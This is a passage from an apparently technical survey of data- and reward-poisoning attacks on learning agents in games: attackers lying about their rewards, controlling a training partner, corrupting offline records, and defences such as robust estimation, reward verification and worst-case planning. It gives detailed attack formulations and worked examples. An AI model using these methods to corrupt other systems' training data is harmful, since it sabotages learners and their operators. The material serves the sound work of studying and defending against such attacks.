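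The lie also depends on the victim ignoring evidence against it. In the multi-step version, the victim's policy depends only on the current step and state, so the victim sticks to its plan even after the attacker makes a move that the attacker's claimed rewards rule out.

### How the victim hedges

A victim who doubts the claim can include more policies in its belief set. McMahan and colleagues assume that the set consists of all mixtures of K base strategies. In a one-shot game, the victim chooses its action probabilities x and a guaranteed payoff z to

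maximise z subject to z ≤ (payoff of x against base strategy k) for k = 1, …, K.

It only has to check the base strategies because its payoff against a mixture is an average of its payoffs against them.

Suppose the victim thinks the attacker will play R at least 60% of the time. The base strategies are then "always R" and "R with probability 0.6". If the victim plays U with probability x, it gets x against the first and 0.4 + 0.2x against the second. Its guaranteed payoff is highest at x = 1, so the victim still plays U and the lie works as well as before. If the victim instead assumes that the attacker will play R at least 40% of the time, its payoff against the second strategy becomes 0.6 − 0.2x. The best choice is then x = 0.5, which guarantees 0.5 and is the same choice the victim would make if it ignored the claim.

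| What the victim expects | Victim's play | Attacker's payoff from L | Victim's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, as the true rewards suggest | D | 0 | 1 |
| R, as the attacker claims | U | 5 | 0 |
| anything | U or D, half the time each | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Ignoring the claim protects the victim from the worst outcome, but the attacker still gets 2.5, because it knows how the victim will play.

If the victim has several optimal policies, the attacker plans for the one that is worst for the attacker. This puts a minimisation inside the attacker's maximisation. Duality removes the minimisation, as in Wu's program for poisoning data, so the attacker can find its best strategy with a single linear program. In games with several steps, both players use backward induction.

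### Choosing what to claim

The attacker also has to choose which false reward function to claim. There are infinitely many, and it would need to know what the victim would infer from each. McMahan and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only claims under which one policy is strictly dominant for the attacker. Any victim who believes that the attacker avoids dominated actions then expects that policy, whatever the other details of the claimed rewards.

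The attacker can therefore choose among deterministic policies instead of reward functions. In a one-shot game, it considers announcing each of its actions, works out the victim's reply and its own best response to that reply, and picks the announcement that earns it the most. To support the announcement, it can pretend to receive a fixed bonus for playing the announced action and nothing otherwise. The paper's formula makes the bonus larger at earlier steps, but this is unnecessary because the players' current actions don't affect future bonuses.

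With 5 steps, 10 states and 10 actions, the attacker has 10⁵⁰ deterministic policies to choose from. McMahan and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step, choosing which action to announce in each state, and needs only 500 small trials. Their claim that it finds the best policy to announce seems to be wrong for games with more than one step.

To see why, suppose the victim can stop at step one, which gives it 0.5 and the attacker nothing, or continue to step two, where the attacker gets 5 if the victim plays U and 4 if it plays D. At step two, a victim who expects the attacker to play L plays U and expects a payoff of 0, while one who expects R plays D and expects 1. The algorithm announces L for step two because 5 is more than 4, so the victim stops at step one and the attacker gets nothing. Announcing R would have persuaded the victim to continue, and the attacker would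 have received 4. The algorithm goes wrong because it fixes the later announcement without considering how it affects the victim's earlier choices. It runs in polynomial time, but with several steps it may fail to find the best lie.

The restriction to dominant strategies can also exclude useful lies. Suppose the victim in the original example has a third action that always gives it a payoff of 0.6, and the attacker wants it to choose that action. A victim who is sure of either L or R never will, because it can get 1 by playing D or U. But if the attacker claimed to be indifferent between L and R, the victim would prefer a certain 0.6 to the 0.5 it could guarantee by mixing. McMahan and colleagues mention an extension to several equally dominant actions that would include this lie, though an attacker with ten actions would then have 1,023 sets of actions to try in each stage game.

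The method works only if the victim doesn't already know the attacker's preferences. If the victim knows the game is zero-sum, it can work out the attacker's rewards from its own, so a false claim about them has no effect.

### Changing how a training partner plays

*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who controls another agent, the victim's peer, while the victim is training. The peer actually follows the attacker's policy, and the victim learns the best response to it. If the victim learns offline, the attacker can control the peer during data collection. Every reward in the data set is genuine, so a check for altered rewards would find nothing.

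The peer has a default policy π₁⁰, and the attacker wants to stay close to it to avoid notice. Let ρ(π₁, π₂) be the victim's average discounted reward when the peer follows π₁ and the victim follows π₂. The attacker's problem is to

minimise the distance between π₁ and π₁⁰

subject to ρ(π₁, π₂†) ≥ ρ(π₁, π₂) + ε

for every deterministic policy π₂ that differs from the target π₂† in some state the victim would reach under the target. The distance measures how much the peer's action probabilities change.

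Once the peer's policy is fixed, the victim faces a single-agent problem whose rewards and transition probabilities are averages over the peer's actions. The attacker can change those averages only within the range that the peer's actions can produce.

Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate this limit with a one-shot game. The peer plays a or b. The victim gets 1 if it plays the same action, 0 if it plays the other one, and r if it does nothing. The peer plays a by default, and the attacker wants the victim to do nothing. However the peer plays, at least one of a and b gives the victim an average reward of 0.5 or more, so the attack is possible only if r is at least 0.5 + ε, where ε is the margin by which doing nothing must beat the other actions. With r = 0.6 and ε = 0.05, the smallest change that works is for the peer to play a with probability 0.55 and b with probability 0.45, which changes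 the two probabilities by a total of 0.9. An attacker who could edit rewards would raise r above 1, whatever it was before.

### Why feasibility is hard to decide

An attacker who can change rewards without limit can always force a deterministic target. When the attacker controls only the peer, however, Mohammadi and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to decide whether any peer policy would work.

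The main obstacle is that the constraints are no longer linear, because the peer's behaviour affects both the victim's rewards in each state and how often the victim gets there. The number of policies the victim could switch to is a lesser obstacle. If every state is reachable under all policies, the attacker only has to compare the target with policies that differ from it in one state, as Rakhsha and colleagues found for single agents. With nine states and two actions, that means 9 comparisons instead of 511.

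The proof translates logical formulas into environments. A formula is a list of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", and it is NP-hard to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. In the environment, the peer picks one term from each clause. If it picks x, the victim follows the target only if the peer's later behaviour in a state belonging to x gives that state a value above 1, and if it picks not-x, the value must be below 0. The peer can't arrange both, so it can't pick x in one clause and not-x in another. It can therefore force the target exactly when some choice of values satisfies the formula.

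The problem becomes a convex program if the peer doesn't affect transitions and the victim visits every state under the target. The paper gives an upper bound on the cost for this case and a lower bound that holds more generally. In the one-shot example, the lower bound is 0.2, the true cost is 0.9 and the upper bound is 1.8. These bounds don't narrow the cost down much, since no change to the peer's probabilities in a single state can exceed 2.

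### Two search algorithms

The first algorithm, conservative policy search, assumes that the attacker knows the environment. It holds the frequency of each state fixed at its current value, which makes the constraints linear, and solves for a better peer policy close to the current one. It then recalculates the frequencies and repeats. In the experiments, no probability in the policy could change by more than 0.01 per iteration. Of the policies it finds that meet the margin, the algorithm keeps the one with the lowest attack cost, but it may find none even if one exists.

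Mohammadi and colleagues tested the attack in two small environments. In the first, which has nine states, both agents choose left or right. The victim gains 5 when their choices match and loses 5 when they don't. The peer normally goes left, and the attacker wants the victim always to go right. In the second, the victim manages a warehouse with room for nine items and the peer generates demand, by default choosing any number from 0 to 9 with equal probability. The attacker wants the victim to restock to seven items. On a laptop, a run of 200 iterations took about 8 seconds for the first environment and 88 seconds for the second.

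The paper shows attack costs only as curves. The algorithm generally found lower-cost attacks than a naive attacker who always goes right or always demands seven items. It also did better than versions that ignored the cost or took large steps. The cost rose, and the search sometimes failed, when the victim optimised less exactly or the attacker controlled the peer only part of the time. For instance, in the one-shot example, if the peer otherwise plays a, an attacker who controls it less than 45% of the time cannot bring the probability of a down to 0.55.

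The second algorithm uses neural networks and doesn't need a model of the environment. The attacker uses PPO to train the peer alongside a stand-in for the victim. The peer gets rewards for staying close to its default and for making the target policy do well compared with the stand-in's best response. The stand-in trains longer than the peer in each round so that it stays close to a best response.

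In one test, both agents move along a line five units long. The victim wants to reach a goal, and the attacker tries to make it stop between 0.25 and 0.75 units short by standing in the way. In a two-dimensional version, the attacker can't block the victim, so the victim instead receives a penalty for coming too close to it. For each setting, the researchers trained five attackers and then five new victims against each one. When the training gave enough weight to forcing the target behavior, victims followed it more closely than they did against simple hand-written attackers. In two dimensions, they kept almost exactly the intended distance from the goal. Training one attacker took a little over half an hour. But in the nine-state environment, this algorithm did no better than the simple alternatives.

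### Equilibrium or best response

Wu and colleagues study an outside attacker who makes the target the only equilibrium of a fictitious game. Learners who believe this game is real are wrong about the rewards but correctly predict how the others will play.

The victim of a lie about rewards is wrong about how the attacker will play. In the example, the victim plays U, its part of (U, R), which is an equilibrium of the claimed game that the victim believes it is playing. But the attacker plays L, and the outcome, (U, L), is not an equilibrium of either game. The victim would do better with D in the true game, and the attacker would do better with R in the claimed game. A victim who ignores the claim only protects itself against the worst case, and its policy need not be part of any equilibrium.

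In Mohammadi and colleagues' work, the peer has no reward function, so there is no equilibrium to reach. The victim only best-responds, and it is right about the peer's behavior as long as the attacker stays in control. If the peer in the one-shot example later returns to its default policy, a victim that has stopped learning keeps doing nothing and gets 0.6, although it could get 1 by playing action *a*.

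Both attacks change what the victim learns or plans. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) instead attacked victims that had finished training. In simulated robot games, they trained opponents that reliably beat a fixed victim after training for less than 3% as many timesteps as the victim had.

If the attacker's player faced two or more learners, the attacker would also have to predict which equilibrium they would reach among themselves. Mohammadi and colleagues leave that case to future work. They expect the attack to be harder to compute, but suggest that the attacker might be able to exploit the learners' conflicting goals to lower the attack's cost.

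## Robust estimation: learning a near-equilibrium from corrupted data

The learners in the earlier sections treat all their data as accurate. A defender can instead assume that some records are false and choose a learning method whose answer stays close to correct whatever those records contain. In 2024, Nika and colleagues applied this approach from robust statistics to offline two-player zero-sum Markov games.

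In the contamination model, an adversary inspects all N clean records and replaces any εN of them with its own. With 10,000 records and ε = 0.01, it can invent the states, actions, rewards and next states in 100 records. The learner doesn't know which records are false. Since the adversary may have any aim, a guarantee has to hold whatever it puts in those 100 records.

The learned joint policy is guaranteed, with high probability, to have a small Nash gap in the true game. If the gap in a zero-sum game is η, Row's policy secures an expected payoff of at least the game's value minus η against any opponent, and Column's policy limits Row's expected payoff to at most the value plus η.

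### Robust regression in a linear game

A large game has too many combinations of state and joint action to estimate each one separately. Nika and colleagues therefore assume a linear Markov game, which describes each combination by a list φ of d known numbers, its features. Expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features, and so are the Q values:

Qₕ(s, a) = φ(s, a) · ωₕ

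The learner only has to estimate the d weights in ωₕ for each step. A game stored as a table is a special case with one feature for each combination of a state and the players' actions. With two players, 10 states and 10 actions per player, d is 1,000.

The algorithm works backwards from the last step. For every record of step h, it adds the reward to the estimated value of the next state, then fits these sums to the features by robust regression. Much like Cui and Du's cautious learner, it then makes two tables of Q values, one lowered by an uncertainty bonus and one raised by it. It solves both and keeps Row's strategy from the lowered table and Column's from the raised one. The bonus also has to allow for the damage that false records could do.

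Ordinary regression would be unsafe here because a single extreme record can distort it as badly as it distorts an average. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, an adversary who rewrites the rewards in a fraction ε of all records can move the average for a combination that makes up a fraction p of the data by at most ε/p. A plain average is therefore fairly robust when rewards are capped and a table stores a separate estimate for each combination. Robust regression matters more when rewards have no cap, or when combinations share weights and a false record about one can therefore distort the estimates for others.

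### How the error grows with ε

No algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of Hdε. Suppose Column can either lose 0.2 to Row for certain or choose a risky action that loses 1 in some rounds and nothing in the rest. The risky action loses in 10% of rounds in one game and 30% in another. If it accounts for a quarter of the data and ε = 0.05, the adversary can rewrite a fifth of its records, which is enough to make data from the first game look like uncorrupted data from the second. Column can't tell the games apart, so in one of them it must lose at least 0.05 more on average than it would with the better choice. With d combinations, at least one makes up no more than 1/d of the data, so the adversary can rewrite a share dε of its records. If the players keep returning to that choice, the loss accumulates over the H steps.

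Nika and colleagues prove four upper bounds. The table gives the part of each bound that comes from corruption. Each bound also has a second part, which shrinks as the number of records grows.

| Coverage | What the adversary may change | Error from corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | whole records | H²dε |
| Unilateral, in the corrupted data | rewards and next states | H²dε |
| Unilateral, in the clean data only | whole records | H²d^(3/2)√ε |
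| As above, and no feature list is close to zero | whole records | H²d³ε |

All but the third match the lower bound's dependence on ε, although their dependence on the horizon is worse. The first assumption seems to require uniform coverage only before the attack. The paper describes it as coverage in the corrupted data, but its formula and the regression result behind it both refer to the policy that collected the clean records.

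The square root in the third row comes from the bonus. In the tabular case, the corruption part of that bonus is proportional to √(ε/p) for a combination that makes up a share p of the data. If ε is 1% and p is 4%, √(ε/p) is 0.5. The fourth row uses a bonus proportional to ε/p, which is 0.25 here and matches the largest shift in a capped average. The proof can use this smaller bonus because of the extra assumption that no feature list is close to zero. This assumption always holds in the tabular case, where every feature list contains a single 1.

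The reward poisoning in earlier sections falls under the second row, but the bound there is too low for uneven data. The full bound is proportional to √(d/c)·ε, where c measures coverage and is at most the share of the rarest relevant combination. Suppose Column can accept a certain loss of 0.5 or choose an action whose loss is always 0 in one game and always 1 in another. A share c of the records show this action, and an adversary with ε = c/2 rewrites half of them. The learner then sees as many zeros as ones in either game, so in one of them it does at least 0.25 worse than the better choice. With d = 2, the formula gives √(c/2), which is 0.02 for c = 0.001 and approaches zero as c does, so multiplying it by a constant can't correct it. The error probably arises because the underlying regression lemma comes from work on Huber's contamination model, in which the corrupted records are selected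 at random, whereas this adversary chooses them. When the data are spread evenly, c is about 1/d and the rate in the table is plausible.

These rates leave out constants and logarithms, but setting those to 1 gives a rough idea of how little corruption the theorems can handle. In the game with 5 steps and d = 1,000, the gap can be at most 5 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound in the first row falls to 0.5 only if the adversary controls no more than 20 records in a million. The bounds in the third and fourth rows stay above 0.5 even if the adversary controls only one record in a billion. The paper has no experiments to show whether the algorithm does better in practice.

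The defender may also need to know ε. Suppose Row's action 1 always gives a reward of 0.5, and action 2 appears in only 1% of the records, always with a reward of 1. These records may be genuine, or an adversary with ε = 0.01 may have planted them to hide that action 2 gives no reward. A learner that does well on clean data has to choose action 2, so it loses 0.5 if the records are false. Nika and colleagues prove that, without uniform coverage, every learner that doesn't know ε faces this problem. They say that uniform coverage removes the need to know ε, because the bonus is then zero, but later they say that the regression method itself requires ε.

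### Corrupted preferences

Nika and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to any number of agents with any mix of interests. Their data contain no rewards, only pairs of trajectories with a preference label from each agent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an agent prefers the trajectory with the higher total reward with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the difference in total reward. This probability is 73% for x = 1 and 99.3% for x = 5. The adversary may replace a share ε of the samples, up to half.

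The learner first estimates each agent's rewards by trimmed maximum likelihood, a form of logistic regression that leaves out the samples that fit worst. It then uses robust regression to estimate Q values. Finally, it picks the joint policy with the smallest estimated Nash gap. It estimates this gap conservatively, using a high estimate of what each player could get by deviating minus a low estimate of what the player gets by following the policy.

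With uniform coverage, the upper bound on the Nash gap is of order ε^(1−o(1)), or nearly proportional to ε. The exact bound multiplies ε by a factor that rises slowly as ε falls. With two agents and a 5% chance of failure, this factor is about 16 for ε = 0.01 and 23 for ε = 0.001, so reducing the corruption tenfold reduces this part of the bound about sevenfold.

The bound also contains a factor of e^H, which the paper's summary of its results leaves out. This factor is 148 for 5 steps and about 22,000 for 10. It arises because large differences in reward are hard to estimate from labels. Suppose the adversary changes 1% of the labels for a pair of trajectories to favour the worse one. If the true difference is 1, the better trajectory's share of wins falls from 73.1% to 72.1%, and the estimated difference falls to 0.95. If the true difference is 5, the share falls from 99.3% to 98.3%, and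 the estimate falls to 4.08, an error about 18 times as large.

Under unilateral coverage, the labels may leave some rewards undetermined, so even a good estimate can be far from the truth. The learner therefore considers all reward functions that explain the labels almost equally well, and uses gradient ascent to search for the one that makes the Nash gap largest. The exact gradient depends on the equilibrium the learner is trying to find, so it instead uses the difference between the average features of the two policies that produced the trajectories. This approximation is biased, but accurate enough to prove a bound that grows with n√ε, where n is the number of agents. Nika and colleagues say it is an open question whether √ε is the best possible rate, because the known lower bounds are linear in ε and assume uniform coverage.

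Both methods have to evaluate every joint policy, which isn't feasible. The paper's third algorithm looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium instead. It solves each stage game with Optimistic Hedge, a no-regret algorithm, and achieves the same √ε rate. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, with a term that grows like (nd)^(log(1/ε)). If nd is 100, that term is about 1.6 billion for ε = 0.01, and it increases as ε falls. Nika and colleagues leave implementing and testing the algorithms to future work.

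### Comparing attack budgets

Wu and colleagues measure an attack by how much it changes the rewards, while Nika and colleagues count how many records it changes. The rock-paper-scissors attack changes two of five records, so its ε is 0.4. With 100 copies of each record, the uneven edit from the section on zero-sum attacks changes only 51 rewards for each of the two joint actions, or 102 of 500 records. This lowers ε to 0.204, with the same total L1 change in the rewards.

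The robust guarantees give almost no information about an attack of this size. The game has nine joint actions, so with all constants set to 1, the bound dε is about 1.8 for the smaller ε and 3.6 for the larger one. The Nash gap in rock-paper-scissors is at most 2. The attacker's target reaches this maximum because each player could gain 1 by switching to Paper.

If the data set contained another 10,000 records of other joint actions, the same 102 edits would give an ε of only about 1%. The attack would work just as well, but the guarantee would not improve, because the two edited joint actions would be rare and coverage would be worse.

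An attacker can also concentrate its edits on one step of a longer game. With 5 steps and ε = 0.02 overall, it could corrupt 10% of one step's records. The 2026 paper rules this out by assuming that at most a fraction ε of the samples is corrupted at each step.

If rewards lie between −b and b, an attacker who edits the rewards in εN records changes them by at most 2bεN in L1 norm. An L1 budget doesn't limit ε in a similar way, because even a small budget can be enough to change every record. Suppose an attacker with a budget of 50 changes each of the 500 rewards by 0.1. Then ε is 1 and none of the theorems apply. Discarding outliers wouldn't help either, because if the attacker shifts all the rewards for a joint action by the same amount, none of them stands out.

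Another result limits the harm from such thin edits. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) proves that if two games' payoffs differ by at most δ everywhere, no player can gain more than 2δ in one game by deviating alone from an equilibrium of the other. In a zero-sum game, the two players' gains add up to at most 2δ. A learner that averages the rewards and solves the resulting game would therefore have a Nash gap of at most 0.2 after these edits. If the attacker instead used its whole budget on one joint action with 100 records, it could move that action's average reward by 0.5, and the bound would be 1. In a zero-sum game with H steps, the bound is 2Hδ if every average reward moves by at most δ and the transition estimates are exact.

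Research on agents that learn by repeated play often measures corruption by its total amount. *Matching Markets meet Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) studies players who learn which partners suit them. It adds up the largest change to any of a player's rewards in each round and assumes that the total is at most C. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) bounds regret when both the players' strategies and the payoffs they observe may be corrupted. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) proves that mirror descent, a standard learning algorithm, still approaches the set of Nash equilibria if the total corruption is finite. In *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026), a player's regret has to grow in proportion to the corruption of its own play, but only with the square root of its opponent's deviations. These guarantees rely on continued play, so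 they do not protect a learner with a fixed data set.

### What a small Nash gap rules out

A bound on the Nash gap protects learners against targets that are far from equilibrium in the true game. In the prisoner's dilemma from the section on online attacks, each prisoner gains 1 by confessing, so mutual silence has a Nash gap of 2. If a robust learner guarantees a gap of at most 0.1, the prisoners' probabilities of staying silent add up to at most 0.1. In matching pennies with average payoffs of 0.5 and −0.5, Column would gain 1 by leaving (heads, heads), so a bound below 1 rules out that target.

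For a pure target in a one-shot game, the Nash gap equals the price k that Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider would have to be ready to pay. A learner with a guaranteed Nash gap of at most η therefore cannot be steered to any pure target whose price is above η. The guarantee does not protect against targets with a price of zero, which are the true game's own pure equilibria.

When the players' interests partly coincide, a bound on the Nash gap may not limit how much an attacker can reduce their payoffs. In the coordination game that pays each player 2 at (1, 1) and 1 at (2, 2), both joint actions are strict equilibria with a Nash gap of zero. An attacker who moves the learners from the first to the second halves their payoffs without violating any bound on the gap. If (1, 1) paid 100 instead of 2, they would lose 99% of their payoffs, and the gap would still be zero. Better estimation or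 more data can't strengthen the guarantee in this respect, because the limitation follows from the definition of the Nash gap.

The attacker may need very few records to cause such a switch. Nika and colleagues' learner picks the policy with the smallest estimated gap, and that gap depends on how uncertain the estimates are. In a simplified version that observes rewards directly and uses a bonus of 1/√N for a joint action with N records, the estimated gap at either pure equilibrium is 4/√N. Suppose the data contain 100 records of (1, 1), 90 of (2, 2) and 55 of each of the other two joint actions. The estimated gaps are 0.400 at (1, 1) and 0.422 at (2, 2), so the learner chooses (1, 1). If the attacker replaces six records of (1, 1) with records of (2, 2), the gaps become 0.413 and 0.408, and the learner switches to (2, 2). The attacker has changed only 2% of the data, and each false record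 contains the correct reward for its joint action.

Other work treats the choice between equilibria as a problem even without an attacker. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that many algorithms converge to some equilibrium, although players can do much better at some equilibria than at others. *DICE* (2026), a paper on coordination among language-model agents, proves that total losses can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even if the agents play an equilibrium in every round. In the coordination game, the players earn 4 in total at the better equilibrium and 2 at the worse one. If they play the worse one in a tenth of rounds, they earn an average of 0.2 less per round, or 200 less over 1,000 rounds.

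The attacker has even more freedom when the learners seek a coarse correlated equilibrium. If the players randomize jointly between (1, 1) and (2, 2), the result is such an equilibrium whatever the probabilities, so an attacker could also make the learners alternate between the two in any proportion.

In two-player zero-sum games, all equilibria have the same value, so a small gap also limits how much either player can lose. An outsider who cares about something other than the players' payoffs can still benefit. In matching pennies, both players choose heads in 25% of rounds at equilibrium. If each chose heads with probability 0.55, the gap would be 0.1 and they would both choose heads in about 30% of rounds. In the football version, someone betting on the number of goals could benefit from that change.

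A small gap determines the players' behaviour only in games where every approximate equilibrium is close to one particular Nash equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010) calls this property strong approximation stability. The prisoner's dilemma has it because confessing is dominant by a clear margin, but the coordination game doesn't.

For other games, the defender could specify what makes an equilibrium acceptable. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) looks for an equilibrium at which a chosen agent also achieves its goal with at least a given probability. Such a condition could exclude (2, 2) in the coordination game, but the paper tests it by letting the agents play many new episodes, which an offline learner cannot do. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic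 Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) points out that a fixed data set is generally not enough even to check whether a proposed solution is an equilibrium of the true game.

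## Verification, worst-case planning and other defences

Robust estimation assumes nothing about the attacker's goal, which is one reason its guarantees are weak. A defender who knows how the attacker chooses its edits, or can check some rewards against a trusted source, can sometimes do better. Researchers developed almost all the defences below for a single learner, and some backfire when each learner's best action depends on what the others do.

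### Undoing the cheapest attack

An attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible leaves a recognisable pattern in them. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) use this pattern to protect a single agent (*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*). They assume that the attacker makes a target policy optimal by a margin ε, using the edit with the smallest Euclidean norm.

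Suppose there is one state and the true rewards of actions A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0. To make C best by 0.2, the attacker lowers A to 0.4, raises C to 0.6 and leaves B alone. An agent that trusts these rewards plays C and earns a true reward of 0. If the agent knows the attacker's margin is 0.2, it can see that C beats A by exactly that amount, so the true rewards could be 0.4 + α for A and 0.6 − α for C, for any α ≥ 0. B's reward must be genuine, because B is 0.6 behind C, which is more than the attacker needed.

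The agent then chooses the probabilities that give the highest expected reward in the worst case. If it played C more often than A, a large α would make its expected reward arbitrarily low. If it plays each half the time, it gets 0.5 whatever α is, and no other choice guarantees more. It would get 0 without a defence and 1 from A.

With several states, the agent solves a linear program to find how often to take each action in each state. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy scores at least as well under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. If actions barely affect transitions, they can also bound its loss relative to that of an undefended agent. Without such a condition, the defence can do worse than the attacker's target by any amount. In a four-state example, the target scored −0.42 under the true rewards, the defence 0.03 and the optimal policy 0.34. In two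 larger environments, random noise added to the poisoned rewards weakened the defence by hiding the exact gaps that the agent looks for.

An agent that doesn't know the margin takes the smallest gap it sees as the margin, unless that gap exceeds a limit set in advance. If the limit is 0.5, the attacker in the example can evade the defence by using a margin of 0.51. This increases the Euclidean size of the edit from 0.85 to 1.07, and the agent goes back to playing C. An agent with no limit would also distrust honest data. If two actions really were worth 1 and 0, it would play each half the time and lose 0.5 on average.

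The defence also depends on how the attacker measures the size of its changes to the rewards. Under the L1 measure used in most attacks on games, lowering A's reward counts the same as raising C's by the same amount. The true rewards could then be any values of at least 0.4 for A and at most 0.6 for C, independently of each other, and the safest choice is to always play A.

### When the target is an equilibrium

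To use this defence in a game, the learners would have to reverse a different attack, one that makes a joint action the only equilibrium. They would also have to allow for the other players in the worst case. In two-player zero-sum games, this can work well. Suppose an attacker wants both players to choose heads in matching pennies, with a margin of 0.1 and the smallest Euclidean change. Row's payoffs change as follows:

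| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | 0.5, becomes −0.05 | −0.5, becomes 0.05 |
| Row plays tails | −0.5, unchanged | 0.5, unchanged |

The players see that Column would lose exactly 0.1 by deviating to tails, so the true payoffs in the first row could be −0.05 + α and 0.05 − α. If payoffs must lie between −1 and 1, α is at most 1.05. Row's safest strategy against every such game and every choice by Column is to play heads with probability 0.513. Column's safest strategy is to play heads half the time. In the true game, this pair of strategies has a Nash gap of 0.013, compared with 1 for the attacker's target.

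The same reasoning does harm in the coordination game, which gives each player 2 at (1, 1), 1 at (2, 2) and 0 otherwise. Suppose the attacker makes action 2 dominant for both players by a margin of 0.1. Row's rewards against Column's action 1 change from 2 and 0 to 0.95 and 1.05, and Column's change in the same way. If rewards must lie between 0 and 2, each player's safest strategy is to play action 1 with probability 1/3. When both do this, each gets 2/3 on average, less than the 1 each would get by playing the attacker's target, (2, 2). Each guards against the other's worst choice, although they want the same thing. To do better, they would have to agree on which plausible game to believe.

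### Defence as a game against the attacker

Worst-case planning also works against attackers who interfere while an agent is acting. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), an attacker can alter the state, the victim's observation of it, the victim's action and the reward. The victim follows a fixed policy, so changing a reward lowers what it receives without affecting how it acts, and the attack is not poisoning in the strict sense.

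A victim with a fixed policy is part of the attacker's environment, so finding the best attack is an ordinary planning problem, with extra states that record what has happened so far in the current step. The attacker can solve this problem in polynomial time if rewards take finitely many values or if the attacker can't alter them.

The victim chooses its policy first, knowing that the attacker will respond as well as it can. If the attacker can falsify observations, even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to compute. If it can't, and the victim sees the true state, backward induction finds the best defence in polynomial time for a finite horizon. At each step, the victim works out how the attacker would respond to each action and picks the action with the best result. For instance, an action worth 3 that the attacker can't replace is better than an action worth 10 that it can replace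 with one worth −5. The victim gains nothing by randomising, because the attacker sees the chosen action before responding.

McMahan and colleagues illustrate this on a 10×10 grid with dangerous cells and two regions where an attacker can act unobserved. The ordinary optimal path earned 3 without an attack and −160 when the attacker could change actions. The defence found a path between the two regions and still earned 3.

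They say that the results hold for several victims if one treats their joint action as a single action, though the victims may have to correlate their choices. This treats the victims as a team with one total to maximise, which doesn't describe players with conflicting interests. The problem also grows exponentially with the number of victims. In principle, the attacker's planning problem can include a victim that learns, since its policy may depend on past events. But the problem's size then depends on the number of possible histories, which is enormous for any learner with a long memory.

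### Checking rewards against a trusted source

Learners that can verify some rewards don't have to guess what the attacker did. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies this for one learner in a bandit problem, where the learner repeatedly chooses among K actions and there are no states. Without verification, an attacker who sees each action can defeat any algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows only like log T. The attacker replaces the reward for every action except the target with 0, and needs to alter only about log T rewards.

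In the simplest defence, the learner first explores and verifies every reward until the probability that it has picked the wrong action is at most 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. It then repeats the action it picked and ignores all further rewards, so false ones have no effect. The number of checks grows like log T divided by the square of the gap between the best action and the others. With two actions, a million rounds and a constant factor of 1, this is about 55 checks for a gap of 0.5 and 1,400 for a gap of 0.1. Rangi and colleagues prove that checks on the order of log T are also necessary.

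They also prove that, if the learner can make at most B checks and the attacker has no limit, the learner's regret can be as high as T√(K/B), up to a constant. With K = 2 actions, T = 1,000,000 rounds and B = 10,000 checks, that is about 14,000, ten times the usual worst case of √(KT). The two results are compatible because the second includes cases where the actions are so close that 10,000 checks can't settle which is better.

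Rangi and colleagues leave the extension to reinforcement learning open. In a game, the learners could save on checks by verifying only the equilibrium they have computed. Each player needs to know its reward at that equilibrium and after each of its own deviations. This requires checking 19 of the 100 joint actions when two players have ten actions each, and 11 of 1,024 when ten players have two actions each. In a game with several steps, the players would have to repeat these checks in every state. In rock-paper-scissors, a few checks around (Rock, Rock) would show that Paper beats Rock after all.

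But this test can't stop an attacker from moving learners from one true equilibrium to another. In the coordination game, an attacker can make (2, 2) the only equilibrium by raising Row's reward at (2, 1) and Column's at (1, 2). To test (2, 2), Row checks its own reward at (1, 2) and Column checks its own at (2, 1), and the attacker has changed neither. The players correctly conclude that (2, 2) is an equilibrium and never discover the tampering.

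### Looking for signs of tampering

Random checks catch some attacks more easily than others with the same L1 cost. In the data set with 100 copies of each of the five rock-paper-scissors records, the even edit changes 200 of the 500 rewards and the uneven one changes 102. Ten random checks have a 0.6% chance of missing the even edit and a 10% chance of missing the uneven one. The uneven edit also avoids odd-looking rewards such as 0.01.

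Han and colleagues similarly note that an attack is easy to detect if it uses payoffs outside the usual set, but can be hard to detect if it stays within that set. Screening for unusual payoffs still raises the attack's cost when the attacker must choose one fixed payoff for each joint action. In rock-paper-scissors, it nearly doubled the cost.

They also suggest that a defender who catches small changes raises the attacker's cost, perhaps until the attacker does best by leaving the game alone. Suppose success is worth 5 to an attacker whose edits cost 2.02. If monitoring triples the cost of each unit of change, the attack costs 6.06 and is no longer worthwhile. This incentive argument applies to any number of players, but Han and colleagues don't model the defender or test a detector.

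### Learning despite corrupted episodes

An online learner can keep exploring, so it can recover from false feedback if there isn't too much of it. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) consider one learner and an adversary who replaces the rewards and transitions in C episodes, where the learner doesn't know C. A few false episodes at the start can make standard algorithms abandon good actions.

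The defence runs about log T copies of a learning algorithm side by side. Copy ℓ learns mainly from a random sample of about one in 2^ℓ episodes. If 1,000 episodes are corrupted, the tenth copy's sample contains about one of them. The copies with small samples learn slowly but reliably, and they rule out actions for the faster copies. When an episode begins with a fast copy choosing actions, the defence sometimes switches to a slower one partway through, so that the slower one also learns about the states the fast one visits.

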